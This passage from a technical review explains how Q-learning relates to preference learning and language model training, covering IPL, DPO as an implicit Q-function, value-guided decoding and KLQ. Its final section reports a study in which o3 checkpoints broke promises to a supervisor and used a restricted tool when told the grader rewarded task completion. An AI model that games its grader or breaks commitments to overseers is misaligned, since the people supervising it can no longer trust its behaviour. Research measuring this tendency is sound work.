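Q-learning may learn unusually fast when its reward is an estimated advantage, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best. In 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience with an advantage estimated from 100,000 comparisons than with the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the partial-return fit works so well in practice even though it describes human preferences poorly. In the conference version, Knox and colleagues (2024) added that acting greedily on the estimated advantage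 beat every method that included a reinforcement learning step.

### How errors create loops

In practice, estimates contain errors, and Q-learning can add them up. Suppose an agent in state A can either finish the task (fitted value 0.3) or move to state B (fitted value 0.1). From B, it can only return to A (fitted value 0.2). A greedy agent in A finishes the task because 0.3 is greater than 0.1.

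A Q-learning agent treats the same numbers as rewards that it can collect repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, the value *V* of circling forever from A satisfies

$$V = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.9^2\, V$$

$$V = \frac{0.28}{0.19} \approx 1.47$$

This is almost five times the value of finishing, so the agent circles. It would do so at any discount factor above about 0.55.

The fitted values rank the actions in A correctly but are too high. The best action in each state should score 0, and here the best actions score 0.3 and 0.2. The error comes from the same undetermined constant, so comparisons of equal-length clips can't correct it. In 2014, Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agents fell into similar loops when trainers gave mostly positive scores.

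The Atari contractors' preference for hitting the ball in *Breakout* may have produced another case. A good hit has an advantage of about 0, while a miss has a strongly negative advantage because it loses future points. If the reward model shifts both values upwards, every hit earns a reward, which could explain why the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball. Ibarz and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

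### Fixing the level

One correction is to subtract the highest fitted value in each state from all the values there. In the example, finishing becomes 0, moving to B becomes −0.2 and returning becomes 0. Circling is then worth about −1.05, so the Q-learning agent finishes. When Knox and colleagues tried this in 90 small grid worlds, planning with the corrected values as rewards did exactly as well as acting greedily.

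They still advise against it, because if people had in fact judged by partial return, the fitted values would be rewards, and the subtraction would erase the difference between a state where every action is good and one where every action is bad.

Their preferred remedy lets a clip continue past the end of an episode and counts each step after the end as 0. Suppose one three-step clip finishes the task on its first step and another never finishes. Adding 1 to every fitted value before the end raises the first clip's total by 1 and the second's by 3. This changes the predicted preference, so the answers now contain evidence about the constant.

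In 30 random grid worlds, these longer clips moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Agents that used the fitted values as rewards did poorly without these clips and much better with them. Greedy agents hardly needed them, because adding the same constant to every action's value doesn't change which action has the highest value.

Knox and colleagues then compared the two approaches in 1,080 runs and found that they performed differently in only 75. In 73 of those, the sign of the total reward around the most rewarding loop predicted which did better. If some loop has a positive total, an agent that maximises long-term reward never chooses to end the task. If every loop has a negative total, it tries to end the task any way it can, even when it should keep going. The researchers couldn't say what determines the sign, so an engineer can't know in advance which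 bias to expect.

A program that followed the regret model generated all the comparisons in these experiments, so the results show what happens if people judge by regret. The evidence that people do judge this way comes from the delivery game.

Contrastive Preference Learning, another method from 2023, avoids the problem by fitting a policy directly. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) explains that the method relies on a version of reinforcement learning that rewards varied behaviour, in which an action's optimal advantage is a constant times the logarithm of its probability under the best policy. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the advantages can't all increase together.

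### Fitting Q-values to the comparisons

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, also dispensed with the reward model, but they kept the assumption that people add up rewards. Their method, IPL, uses the fact that, for a fixed policy, each set of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function. The Q-learning target adds a reward to the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging that equation, known as the Bellman equation, recovers the reward:

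$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

In the first worked example of a Q-learning update, the target was 2.3, the next state's value was 2 and γ was 0.9. The inverse formula recovers the reward, 2.3 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.5.

IPL adds up these implied rewards over each clip, puts the sums into the usual Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the Q-network until the predicted preferences match people's answers:

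$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = -\sum \log P_Q(\text{preferred clip}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_Q(s,a)^2\right]$$

Between these adjustments, IPL updates *V* with an existing algorithm, which was implicit Q-learning (IQL) in the main experiments. IPL also trains the final policy network the way IQL does.

The second term, called regularisation, penalises large implied rewards. Without it, the undetermined constant can keep rising and raise the Q-values too, so training may never converge. Removing the penalty cut IPL's score from 74 to 10 on Hopper's replay data and from 58 to 14 on a task where a robot arm moves a can.

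The penalty sets the level of the rewards by keeping them near zero, which makes training stable. That level isn't necessarily the correct one, so in a task that can end early, the agent could still learn to finish too soon or too late.

Hejna and Sadigh proved that, under ideal conditions, IPL reaches the same policy as fitting a reward model with the same penalty and then finding the best policy for that model. Any difference between the two approaches in practice must therefore come from those conditions not being met.

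### IPL against a reward model with implicit Q-learning

The main benchmark uses fixed datasets and real people's preferences. The table shows average final scores over five runs. The second column shows scores for IQL trained on the true reward, and the third for an ordinary reward model followed by IQL, as Hejna and Sadigh implemented it. Preference Transformer, also followed by IQL, is a much larger reward model that takes earlier steps into account. "Skilled" recordings come from proficient operators, and "mixed" ones from people of varying ability.

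| Dataset | True reward | Reward model | Preference Transformer | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 83 | 70 | 85 | 74 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 74 | 103 | 69 | 75 |
| Walker, replay | 73 | 69 | 71 | 60 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 108 | 109 | 110 | 109 |
| Lifting a block, skilled | 97 | 99 | 92 | 98 |
| Lifting a block, mixed | 87 | 90 | 87 | 87 |
| Moving a can, skilled | 75 | 76 | 70 | 75 |
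| Moving a can, mixed | 56 | 54 | 51 | 58 |

Hejna and Sadigh count IPL as equal to or better than their ordinary reward model on six of the eight datasets, but its average score was higher on only two. Across all eight, IPL averaged about 79 and the reward model 84, with most of the gap coming from one Hopper dataset. IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2.

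Careful tuning had a larger effect than removing the reward model. On Hopper's replay data, Hejna and Sadigh's reward model scored 70, whereas an earlier implementation of the same kind of model had scored 12. The difference supports one of their arguments for IPL, that a separate reward network has many settings that are easy to get wrong, such as when to stop training it.

The benchmark didn't include zero or random rewards. On Walker's medium and expert data, all the methods in the table scored between 108 and 110, so that dataset may be of little use for judging how well any of them learned people's preferences.

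In a second test, a program supplied between 500 and 4,000 comparisons for each of five robot arm tasks. With 4,000, IPL succeeded at pressing a button 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the method that used a reward model, but it did slightly worse at sweeping an object into a hole. These figures are the best averages reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires the true score. Reporting the best average matters for IPL because its performance often peaked early and then declined. Its implied reward and its policy both change throughout training, which Hejna and Sadigh call a core limitation.

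IPL also saves some memory. It used about 279,000 network parameters, compared with 348,000 for the ordinary reward model and 2.9 million for Preference Transformer. With IPL and the reward-model version each limited to about 14,000 parameters, IPL did better, and the reward-model version needed more than twice as many to match it.

### What is lost without a separate reward

Leike and colleagues argued for reward models partly because engineers could test the goal separately from the agent, correct it and reuse it. IPL lacks some of these advantages. Engineers can still calculate its implied reward and check it against new comparisons, but that check can miss errors in the Q-values. If the value of the next state is 2 too high and the Q-value is 1.8 too high, the errors cancel at γ = 0.9 and the implied reward is still right, but the agent may be overestimating every action that leads to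 that state.

The implied reward is also harder to reuse, because it has to be separated from estimates of what happens next, which reflect the environment in which the agent learned. Skalse and colleagues' results show how such an inferred reward can fail when the outcomes of actions change.

Advantages are tied even more closely to one environment. Suppose an advantage learned in a house penalises every step away from the front door. If someone locks that door and opens the back one, an agent following the old advantage still goes to the front. A reward for getting outside would remain correct, and Q-learning would no longer be redundant, because it could use that reward to find the new route.

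In an unchanged environment, acting greedily on an advantage has a safety benefit because the agent doesn't seek out distant states where it expects inflated rewards. In the two-room example, a greedy agent would leave the room it knew only if the fitted value of the step towards the door were itself too high. Errors can still make the agent choose a bad action wherever the comparisons cover the available actions poorly.

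### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

If people's answers don't fit an algorithm's assumption, researchers can change the assumption or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the answers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, steering some participants in the delivery game towards partial return and others towards regret.

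Displaying each clip's partial return or regret next to it made participants' answers follow that quantity more closely, even though nobody told them to use it. Rewards learned from those answers also led to nearly optimal policies more often. Each group had about 40 participants. This was a proof of concept, because calculating either quantity requires the true reward, and preferences aren't needed when the true reward is known.

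The researchers then trained one group of ten people to calculate regret and another to calculate partial return, and to choose by that quantity. Both groups' answers clearly shifted toward the quantity they were taught. Training in regret improved the learned rewards, but training in partial return made them worse. The researchers attribute the decline to information that partial-return answers leave out, such as the undetermined constant.

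Training carried over only partly to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. People trained in partial return still judged more by it, while people trained in regret answered much like an untrained group. Calculating regret may have tired the regret group, who reported more difficulty concentrating. They also had less room to change, because the untrained group already judged largely by regret. The learned rewards still improved for both trained groups.

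The simplest intervention changed only the wording of the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group of nine people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another group of nine saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first wording produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return, and the second produced a shift towards regret that could have been due to chance.

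In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked a third question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to draw attention to where the van ended up, even when that was due to luck. The only significant shift was towards regret, which does not depend on luck, so the effect of a question is hard to predict without testing it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that these methods change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible within the experiments, because the researchers told participants exactly what each outcome was worth. For the same reason, the experiments can't show what would happen to someone's own values. Someone with a settled view of good driving may translate it into the requested form, but someone still working out what a good robot gait looks like may form a different view if the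 question directs attention to the next second instead of the whole movement. The researchers themselves cite studies in which annotators overrode their own judgment because they knew their answers would train a system.

Which question to ask annotators also depends on how the algorithm uses the answers. Q-learning adds up future rewards itself, so it needs judgments of immediate outcomes. But annotators who judge only immediate outcomes have to prefer the car that is about to hit the wall to the one that has scraped it, and the reward model can learn how bad a crash is only from clips that show one. An agent that acts greedily needs judgments of decisions. From these it can learn to avoid the wall before any crash, provided that the annotators recognise the danger. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgment. A person can prefer winning a lottery to losing it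 and still think that buying the ticket was a mistake.

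## 2024 to 2026: Q-learning in language model training

In language model training, annotators usually compare two complete answers to the same prompt. Because the answers are complete, it matters less whether annotators judge by collected reward or by regret. But the reward model gives each complete answer a single score, and the language model makes hundreds of choices while writing it.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the token-level view of reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is that text with the token added, so transitions are deterministic. An episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Apart from any penalties, the reward is zero until the end, when it is the reward model's score. The discount factor is usually 1. A token's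 Q-value is therefore the score the finished answer should get if the model writes that token next and continues well, minus any penalties along the way.

The undetermined constant in the reward does less harm here than in games and robot tasks. The reward model scores each answer once, so adding 5 to every score raises every Q-value by 5, however long the answers are, and the best token stays the same. Comparing answers to one prompt also can't show whether the answers to another prompt are better, but the model never has to choose between prompts.

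### Why policy gradient methods became standard

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of large-scale reinforcement learning on language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI used PPO, and policy gradient methods like PPO still dominate.

A pretrained language model is already a policy because it outputs a probability for every possible next token. A policy gradient method can adjust those probabilities directly. A Q-network needs values instead, and a network with random values would generate gibberish that no reward model could usefully score. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) calls this starting problem a key barrier to using Q-functions for language.

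The vocabulary is also large, typically 32,000 to 150,000 tokens. A network can output a value for each token, as DQN does for each button, but at each position a recorded answer shows what followed only one of them. The maximum in the Q-learning target is therefore taken over many more values that may be wrong. With 50,000 tokens and independent errors between −1 and 1, the earlier formula gives an average overestimate of almost exactly 1. If the action is a whole answer, there are so many possible actions that *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) calls it infeasible to build a network that evaluates each one.

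The reward also comes only at the end of an answer, and ordinary Q-learning carries it back one step at a time, as in the corridor example. The score of a 200-token answer could need 200 rounds of updates to reach the first token, and the model rarely writes the same answer twice.

Policy gradient methods produce noisy estimates. Yang and colleagues point out that this noise is easier to reduce for language than for robots, because a program can restart from any prompt and sample many answers. GRPO, a popular method, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. It needs no critic, whereas PPO's critic is typically a second full-sized language model that doubles the memory required. Training an actor through its critic, as SAC does, would require even more resources, and Yang and colleagues found no examples of it in language model training.

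### From Q-values to token probabilities

The KL penalty creates a link between Q-values and probabilities that removes several of these obstacles. Most developers already use this penalty, which reduces the model's reward as its probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty keeps the text plausible and makes the reward model harder to exploit.

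For a single choice of token, the best policy π maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[Q(a) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right]$$

where π_ref is the reference model and the temperature τ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another can't bring any gain. That requires the expression in the brackets to have the same value for every token. If *V* is that value, rearranging gives the KL-regularised policy:

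$$\pi(a) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{(Q(a)-V)/\tau}, \qquad V = \tau \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\tau}$$

The formula for *V* follows because the probabilities must add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their Q-values are 0 and 1, and τ is 0.5. The weights are 0.9 × *e*⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × *e*² = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.64, gives new probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. *V* is 0.5 × log 1.64, or about 0.25.

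The new policy collects an average reward of 0.45 and incurs a penalty of 0.20, which leaves 0.25, the same as *V*. Keeping the reference probabilities would give a reward of 0.10 with no penalty. Always choosing the better token, as ordinary Q-learning would, gives a reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.15. A lower temperature makes the policy greedier. At τ = 0.1 the better token gets more than 99.9% of the probability, and at τ = 5 it gets only 12%.

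The penalty provides some of the pessimism that offline learners need. In the earlier offline example, a network gave an untried action a value of 6 and the recorded action a value of 1. Suppose the reference model gives the untried action a probability of one in a million and otherwise chooses the recorded action. At τ = 0.5, the new policy chooses the untried action only 2% of the time. If the reference probability is one in a thousand, the new policy chooses it 96% of the time. The penalty therefore protects against errors in the value of text that the reference model would hardly ever write, but much less against errors in the value of text that is merely unusual.

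*V* also uses a soft maximum over tokens instead of an ordinary one, so tokens that are unlikely under the reference model have little effect. If the reference model spread its probability evenly over many equally good tokens, errors between −1 and 1 would raise *V* by about 0.30 at τ = 0.5, whereas they would raise an ordinary maximum by nearly 1.

### How a preference-tuned model contains Q-values

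The formula also works in reverse. Given a policy and a reference model, it returns the Q-values, up to the unknown *V*:

$$Q(s,a) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V(s)$$

In the example, the second token's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.45, which gives 0.5 × log 4.5 + 0.25 = 1, the original Q-value. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used this relationship in *From r to Q* to reinterpret Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They derived DPO token by token, whereas the original derivation treated each answer as a single action.

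With a discount factor of 1, the Q-value of a token is its reward plus the value of the next state, *V*(*s′*). Combining this with the formula above gives the reward for one token:

$$r(s,a) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V(s) - V(s')$$

When these rewards are summed over an answer, each intermediate *V* appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. The value at the end is zero, and only the value of the prompt remains:

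$$\text{total reward} = V(\text{prompt}) + \tau\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Two answers to the same prompt share the same *V*(prompt), so it cancels when one answer's sum is subtracted from the other's. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss. If the two tokens in the example were complete answers, their sums would be 0.75 and −0.25. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the second answer is 73%.

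This is why Rafailov and colleagues describe a language model as "secretly" a Q-function. The description is true of every language model, because any set of token probabilities is optimal for some reward. Training on comparisons makes the description useful by selecting a reward that fits people's choices. DPO performs no Q-learning updates, since it neither bootstraps nor explores. It learns an advantage, like the models fitted to comparisons in the previous section, but its advantage includes the KL penalty.

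If the interpretation is right, the model's score for each token should show whether that part of an answer is good or bad. Rafailov and colleagues gave a DPO-trained model two summaries of a post about a job offer. In the second summary, they had changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management one. The model gave the false details low scores and changed its scores for the other words little, although it had been trained on people's judgments of whole summaries only. This is a single example, and the researchers call for larger tests.

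Rafailov and colleagues also tested beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and extends those with the highest total scores. They used a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with the dataset's preferred ones on 256 held-out prompts. Keeping five partial answers instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. They see this as exploitation of the learned reward. The model's weights didn't change during the search, so the errors were already in the implicit Q-values, and stronger maximisation exposed them.

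The same mathematics explains why DPO often makes the preferred answers in its training data less likely. The sum of token scores can't be positive when averaged over text from the reference model. In the two-token example, the average is 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.1 × 0.75 = −0.15. Developers often build the reference model by imitating the preferred answers, so those answers must on average lose probability if the policy changes at all. The probability goes to other answers, including some that no annotator has seen.

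### Steering a frozen model

One way to use Q-values explicitly is to leave the language model unchanged and train a separate value function to adjust its token probabilities during generation. An early example is ILQL, which Charlie Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022 to apply the pessimism of offline Q-learning to language. Yang and colleagues describe it as learning conservative Q-values from recorded text, then using them to shift the model towards tokens with high expected reward.

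Controlled decoding, introduced by Sidharth Mudgal and colleagues in 2023, trains a value function to predict the average score the frozen model would get if it finished the answer unaided. It then raises the probability of tokens with high predictions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, pointed out that this average score is the wrong quantity to predict, because the value function will keep steering the model as it finishes the answer.

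If only the finished answer earns a reward, the correct Q-value under a KL penalty is

$$Q^*(s,a) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{\text{score}/\tau}\right]$$

where the average is over the ways the frozen model might finish the answer. Suppose every continuation after token A scores 0.5. After token B, 40% score 1 and the rest score 0. Controlled decoding favours A, with an average of 0.5 against 0.4. At τ = 0.5, the formula gives A a value of 0.5 and B a value of 0.63. B is the better choice because later steering can make its good continuations more likely.

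The method, also called Q♯ (Q-sharp), trains a network to predict the distribution of final scores:

1. The steered model writes an answer up to a random point.
2. The frozen model finishes it, and the program records the score.
3. The value network trains on all the answers collected so far.
4. The improved network steers the next round.

The first step addresses distribution shift, since a value function trained only on the frozen model's text may be inaccurate on the text that steering produces. The second keeps the training target the same in every round. Q♯ therefore avoids bootstrapping and moving targets. It is value-based but doesn't use the Q-learning update. Because the network predicts a whole distribution, engineers can change τ later without retraining it.

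Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on a puzzle in which several paths lead from a central point and the model must write out the one that reaches a goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches the model to choose its first step at random and then follow that path, so with five paths it is right a fifth of the time. Q♯ came close to perfect accuracy. Controlled decoding did about as well, so this success doesn't depend on the corrected formula. REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, did no better than choosing the first step at random. On a set of school maths problems, Q♯ was more accurate than controlled decoding and stayed closer to the frozen model. A value network with one billion parameters could guide a model with 70 billion. All these tests used correct answers as the reward, not human preferences.

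*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a value function on recorded answers scored by a reward model trained on human preferences. The usual approach trains the prediction at every token towards the answer's final score, which tends to make all the predictions in an answer nearly equal. Hu and colleagues require only the average prediction to match the score. They then steer the language model only where the next token is uncertain. Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best balance of quality and computation, and steering too many could make the answers worse.

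When used to steer every token, Hu and colleagues' value function raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from −6.5 to 16.3 on 100 harmful requests and from 1.8 to 5.5 on 100 ordinary instructions. These prompts came from different collections than the training data, so the results are a modest test of how well the method handles a change in prompts. To reduce the risk of rewarding exploits, Hu and colleagues scored the responses with a different reward model from the one used in training, but both models belong to the Skywork series and may share errors.

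### Training the model itself with a Q-loss

KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the language model's own weights. It defines the Q-values through the model's probabilities, using the reversed formula:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V_\theta(s)$$

A small extra output on the model supplies *V*. When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so the logarithm is zero and every token in a state has the same Q-value. This solves the starting problem, because the model can begin by writing as it did before.

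Training minimises the squared difference between the Q-value and a target *G*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(Q_\theta(s,a) - G\bigr)^2\right]$$

Raising a token's Q-value raises its probability, its state's value or both, so KLQ needs no separate loss for the policy. The same network serves as the policy and the Q-function, which makes KLQ closer to soft Q-learning than to SAC, which has a separate actor. The agent samples tokens from the policy's probabilities instead of always choosing the one with the highest Q-value.

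To cope with the late reward, KLQ builds its targets from the errors at all later steps:

$$G_t = Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{k\ge t} (\lambda\gamma)^{k-t}\,\delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V_\theta(s_{k+1}) - Q_\theta(s_k,a_k)$$

Here *r*ₖ is the reward for token *k*, γ is 1 and λ is 0.95. Suppose every Q-value and every *V* in an answer is 0.2, and the reward model scores the answer 1. The only error is at the last token, and it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The last token's target is then 1, and the target for the token before it is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.96. The target ten tokens before the last is 0.68. One-step Q-learning (λ = 0) would leave every target except the last token's at 0.2.

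The signal still fades over long answers. A hundred tokens before the end, the target is only 0.005 above the old estimate. PPO commonly uses the same kind of weighting, and Yang and colleagues list the resulting loss of signal among PPO's known problems in long reasoning tasks. Brown and colleagues varied λ and found that 0.95 was at or near the best setting, though higher values sometimes led to faster learning at first.

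### The equivalence with a form of PPO

KLQ looks very different from a policy gradient method, but Brown and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to a modified version of PPO. Suppose that in each round the Q-values move only a fraction α of the way to their targets, and that the network fits the result exactly. The new policy π is then the one that maximises

$$\text{expected advantage} - \beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) - \tau D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \beta = \tau\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

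where *D* is the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_old) or log(π/π_ref) over the tokens that the new policy chooses. One version of PPO also penalises moving away from both the previous policy and the reference model, but measures the first distance in the opposite direction. Taking smaller steps in Q-values thus has the same effect as a stronger penalty for leaving the previous policy. With τ = 0.05, moving halfway to the targets gives β = 0.05, and moving a tenth of the way gives β = 0.45.

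The experiments used α = 1, which makes β zero, so the equivalent objective has no penalty for leaving the previous policy. They compared the method with the common version of PPO, which clips its objective to discourage large changes. A real network also doesn't fit its targets exactly. The proof therefore gives a reason the two methods might behave alike, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Still, the choice between a value-based method and a policy gradient method may matter less for language models than Christiano and colleagues' early caution about Q-learning might suggest.

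### Results on summaries and dialogue

Brown and colleagues tested KLQ on summaries of Reddit posts and on the final reply in a conversation with an assistant. Both policies had one billion parameters. The reward models, trained on human preferences, were public and stayed fixed during training, so the objection that Q-learning has to deal with a changing reward didn't apply. Each run produced 75,000 answers in about five hours on four graphics processors, and KLQ and PPO took almost the same time.

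KLQ and PPO reached similar final rewards, although KLQ was at times slightly behind on dialogue. This is a respectable result for KLQ because the settings were defaults that others had tuned for PPO. The researchers also varied τ and plotted the reward model's score against the distance from the reference model. The two methods' curves were similar, and the differences looked mostly like noise, so KLQ didn't achieve a higher score at the same distance.

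GPT-4o mini nevertheless preferred KLQ's answers on both datasets at every value of τ tested. At each setting, it compared answers to the same 32 prompts per dataset and judged each pair in both orders, so the 64 judgments came from only 32 separate comparisons. Because the prompts were reused, agreement across settings is weaker evidence than it looks. Even the 80% confidence intervals were wide. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ may generalise better because it handles the penalty more carefully. The result is consistent with that, but the test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts.

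For the dialogue results, the reward model's name suggests that it measured helpfulness, while the instructions to GPT-4o mini also covered honesty, safety and clarity. A difference in win rate might therefore come from qualities that neither method was training for.

KLQ is on-policy, so it discards each batch of answers after a few passes. Reusing old data was a main attraction of Q-learning for robots, but Brown and colleagues argue that generating text isn't usually the bottleneck. They leave the use of older answers and human demonstrations to future work.

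### Learning from older answers

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. Large training systems often generate answers with one copy of the model while another copy trains, so the answers come from a slightly older policy. Most researchers try to correct for this mismatch, but Ritter and colleagues developed a method, OAPL, that works without correcting for it.

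OAPL uses the earlier equation for an answer's total reward, but with the older copy that wrote the answers in place of the reference model. It trains the model to satisfy that equation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\tau \log\frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})} - \bigl(\text{score} - \hat V\bigr)\right)^2$$

The program estimates the prompt's value, V̂, from a group of answers. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, V̂ at τ = 0.5 is 0.48, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.52. The loss is zero when the correct answer's probability has risen to 2.8 times what it was and each wrong answer's probability has fallen to 0.39 times what it was. These targets don't depend on the policy being trained, so they remain valid as it changes.

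OAPL still worked when the copy of the model that wrote the answers was more than 400 training steps out of date. It did better than a version of GRPO on three mathematics competitions and matched a published coding model while using about a third as many generated answers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) helps explain the choice of V̂. It proves that, for a broad class of updates, learning from another policy's answers keeps the best policy stable only if the method either reweights whole answers or combines a KL penalty with this kind of optimal value as its baseline.

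OAPL estimates the value of the prompt instead of learning it, and doesn't bootstrap. It also reuses data only to a limited extent, because it deletes its stored answers whenever the older copy of the model receives new weights. With a frozen reward model, reusing answers would save computing time but not human labels, unlike relabelling in PEBBLE.

Trajectory Bellman residual minimisation (TBRM) applies the same equation with the usual reference model and takes *V* from the language model's own outputs. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Lianfa Li, 2026) extended it for a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. When the model reached the wrong number, the program changed the target to that number and trained on the attempt as a success. This raised single-attempt accuracy from 56% to 64%. The TBRM loss depends only on the total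 over an answer, so it pushes the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens in the same direction and doesn't identify the token that caused a mistake, although Li describes TBRM as turning one final reward into guidance for every token.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) aims to identify which token made an attempt succeed or fail. Its value function takes several other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards, as input and estimates the value of each token. The method trains this function entirely on recorded data, then uses its estimates in an ordinary policy gradient method. Value learning can therefore be useful even when a policy gradient method does the final training.

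### What the studies measured

These studies mostly measured learned reward, distance from the reference model, accuracy on problems with known answers, or judgments made by another model. People did not judge the answers in the main tests, and no study combined human judgment with prompts from outside the training distribution. The steering experiment by Hu and colleagues came closest because it took prompts from a different source, while the summary and dialogue tests used different prompts from the same source.

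A high learned reward can't fill this gap, as the relearning tests showed. A judge from outside the training can help. In the beam search result, the win rate judged by GPT-4 fell even as the search found answers with a higher implicit reward. But a judge model has its own biases, such as a preference for length, and may share them with the model under test. A small average KL divergence on familiar prompts isn't enough either, because the policy could still move far from the reference on unusual prompts, where the reward model's errors may be larger.

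A direct test would be to train one language model with KLQ and another with PPO, using the same reward model, and then ask people to compare the two models' answers to a new kind of request, such as medical questions after training on Reddit posts. Including answers from the reference model, before any reinforcement learning, would show whether that training had helped on the new prompts.

### Models that follow the grader

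Even with an accurate reward model, the trained model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward, rather than what its developers want. Its behavior looks the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. The study concerns reinforcement learning in general and did not test Q-learning. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped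 these preferences.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. An early version of the model broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

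Harmless coding-style choices showed a similar trend, averaged over 14 tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed little during training. The model had therefore become more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to instructions in general. As a check, the researchers applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style test, its behaviour shifted 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original model.

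The results come from unfinished versions of one model, o3, and the released version also had safety training. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably remove the tendency, because a model that predicts the grader correctly earns the same reward as one that shares the developers' aims. For the same reason, collecting more comparisons might not reveal it. In their 2026 blog post about the study, they recommend checking for the tendency during training as well as after release.

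Like PPO, KLQ trains a model's weights to increase reward, so it could plausibly produce the same tendency. Steering a frozen model doesn't change its weights, which might avoid the tendency, but the value function still favours text that the grader scores highly. No one has yet tested KLQ or the steering methods in this way.
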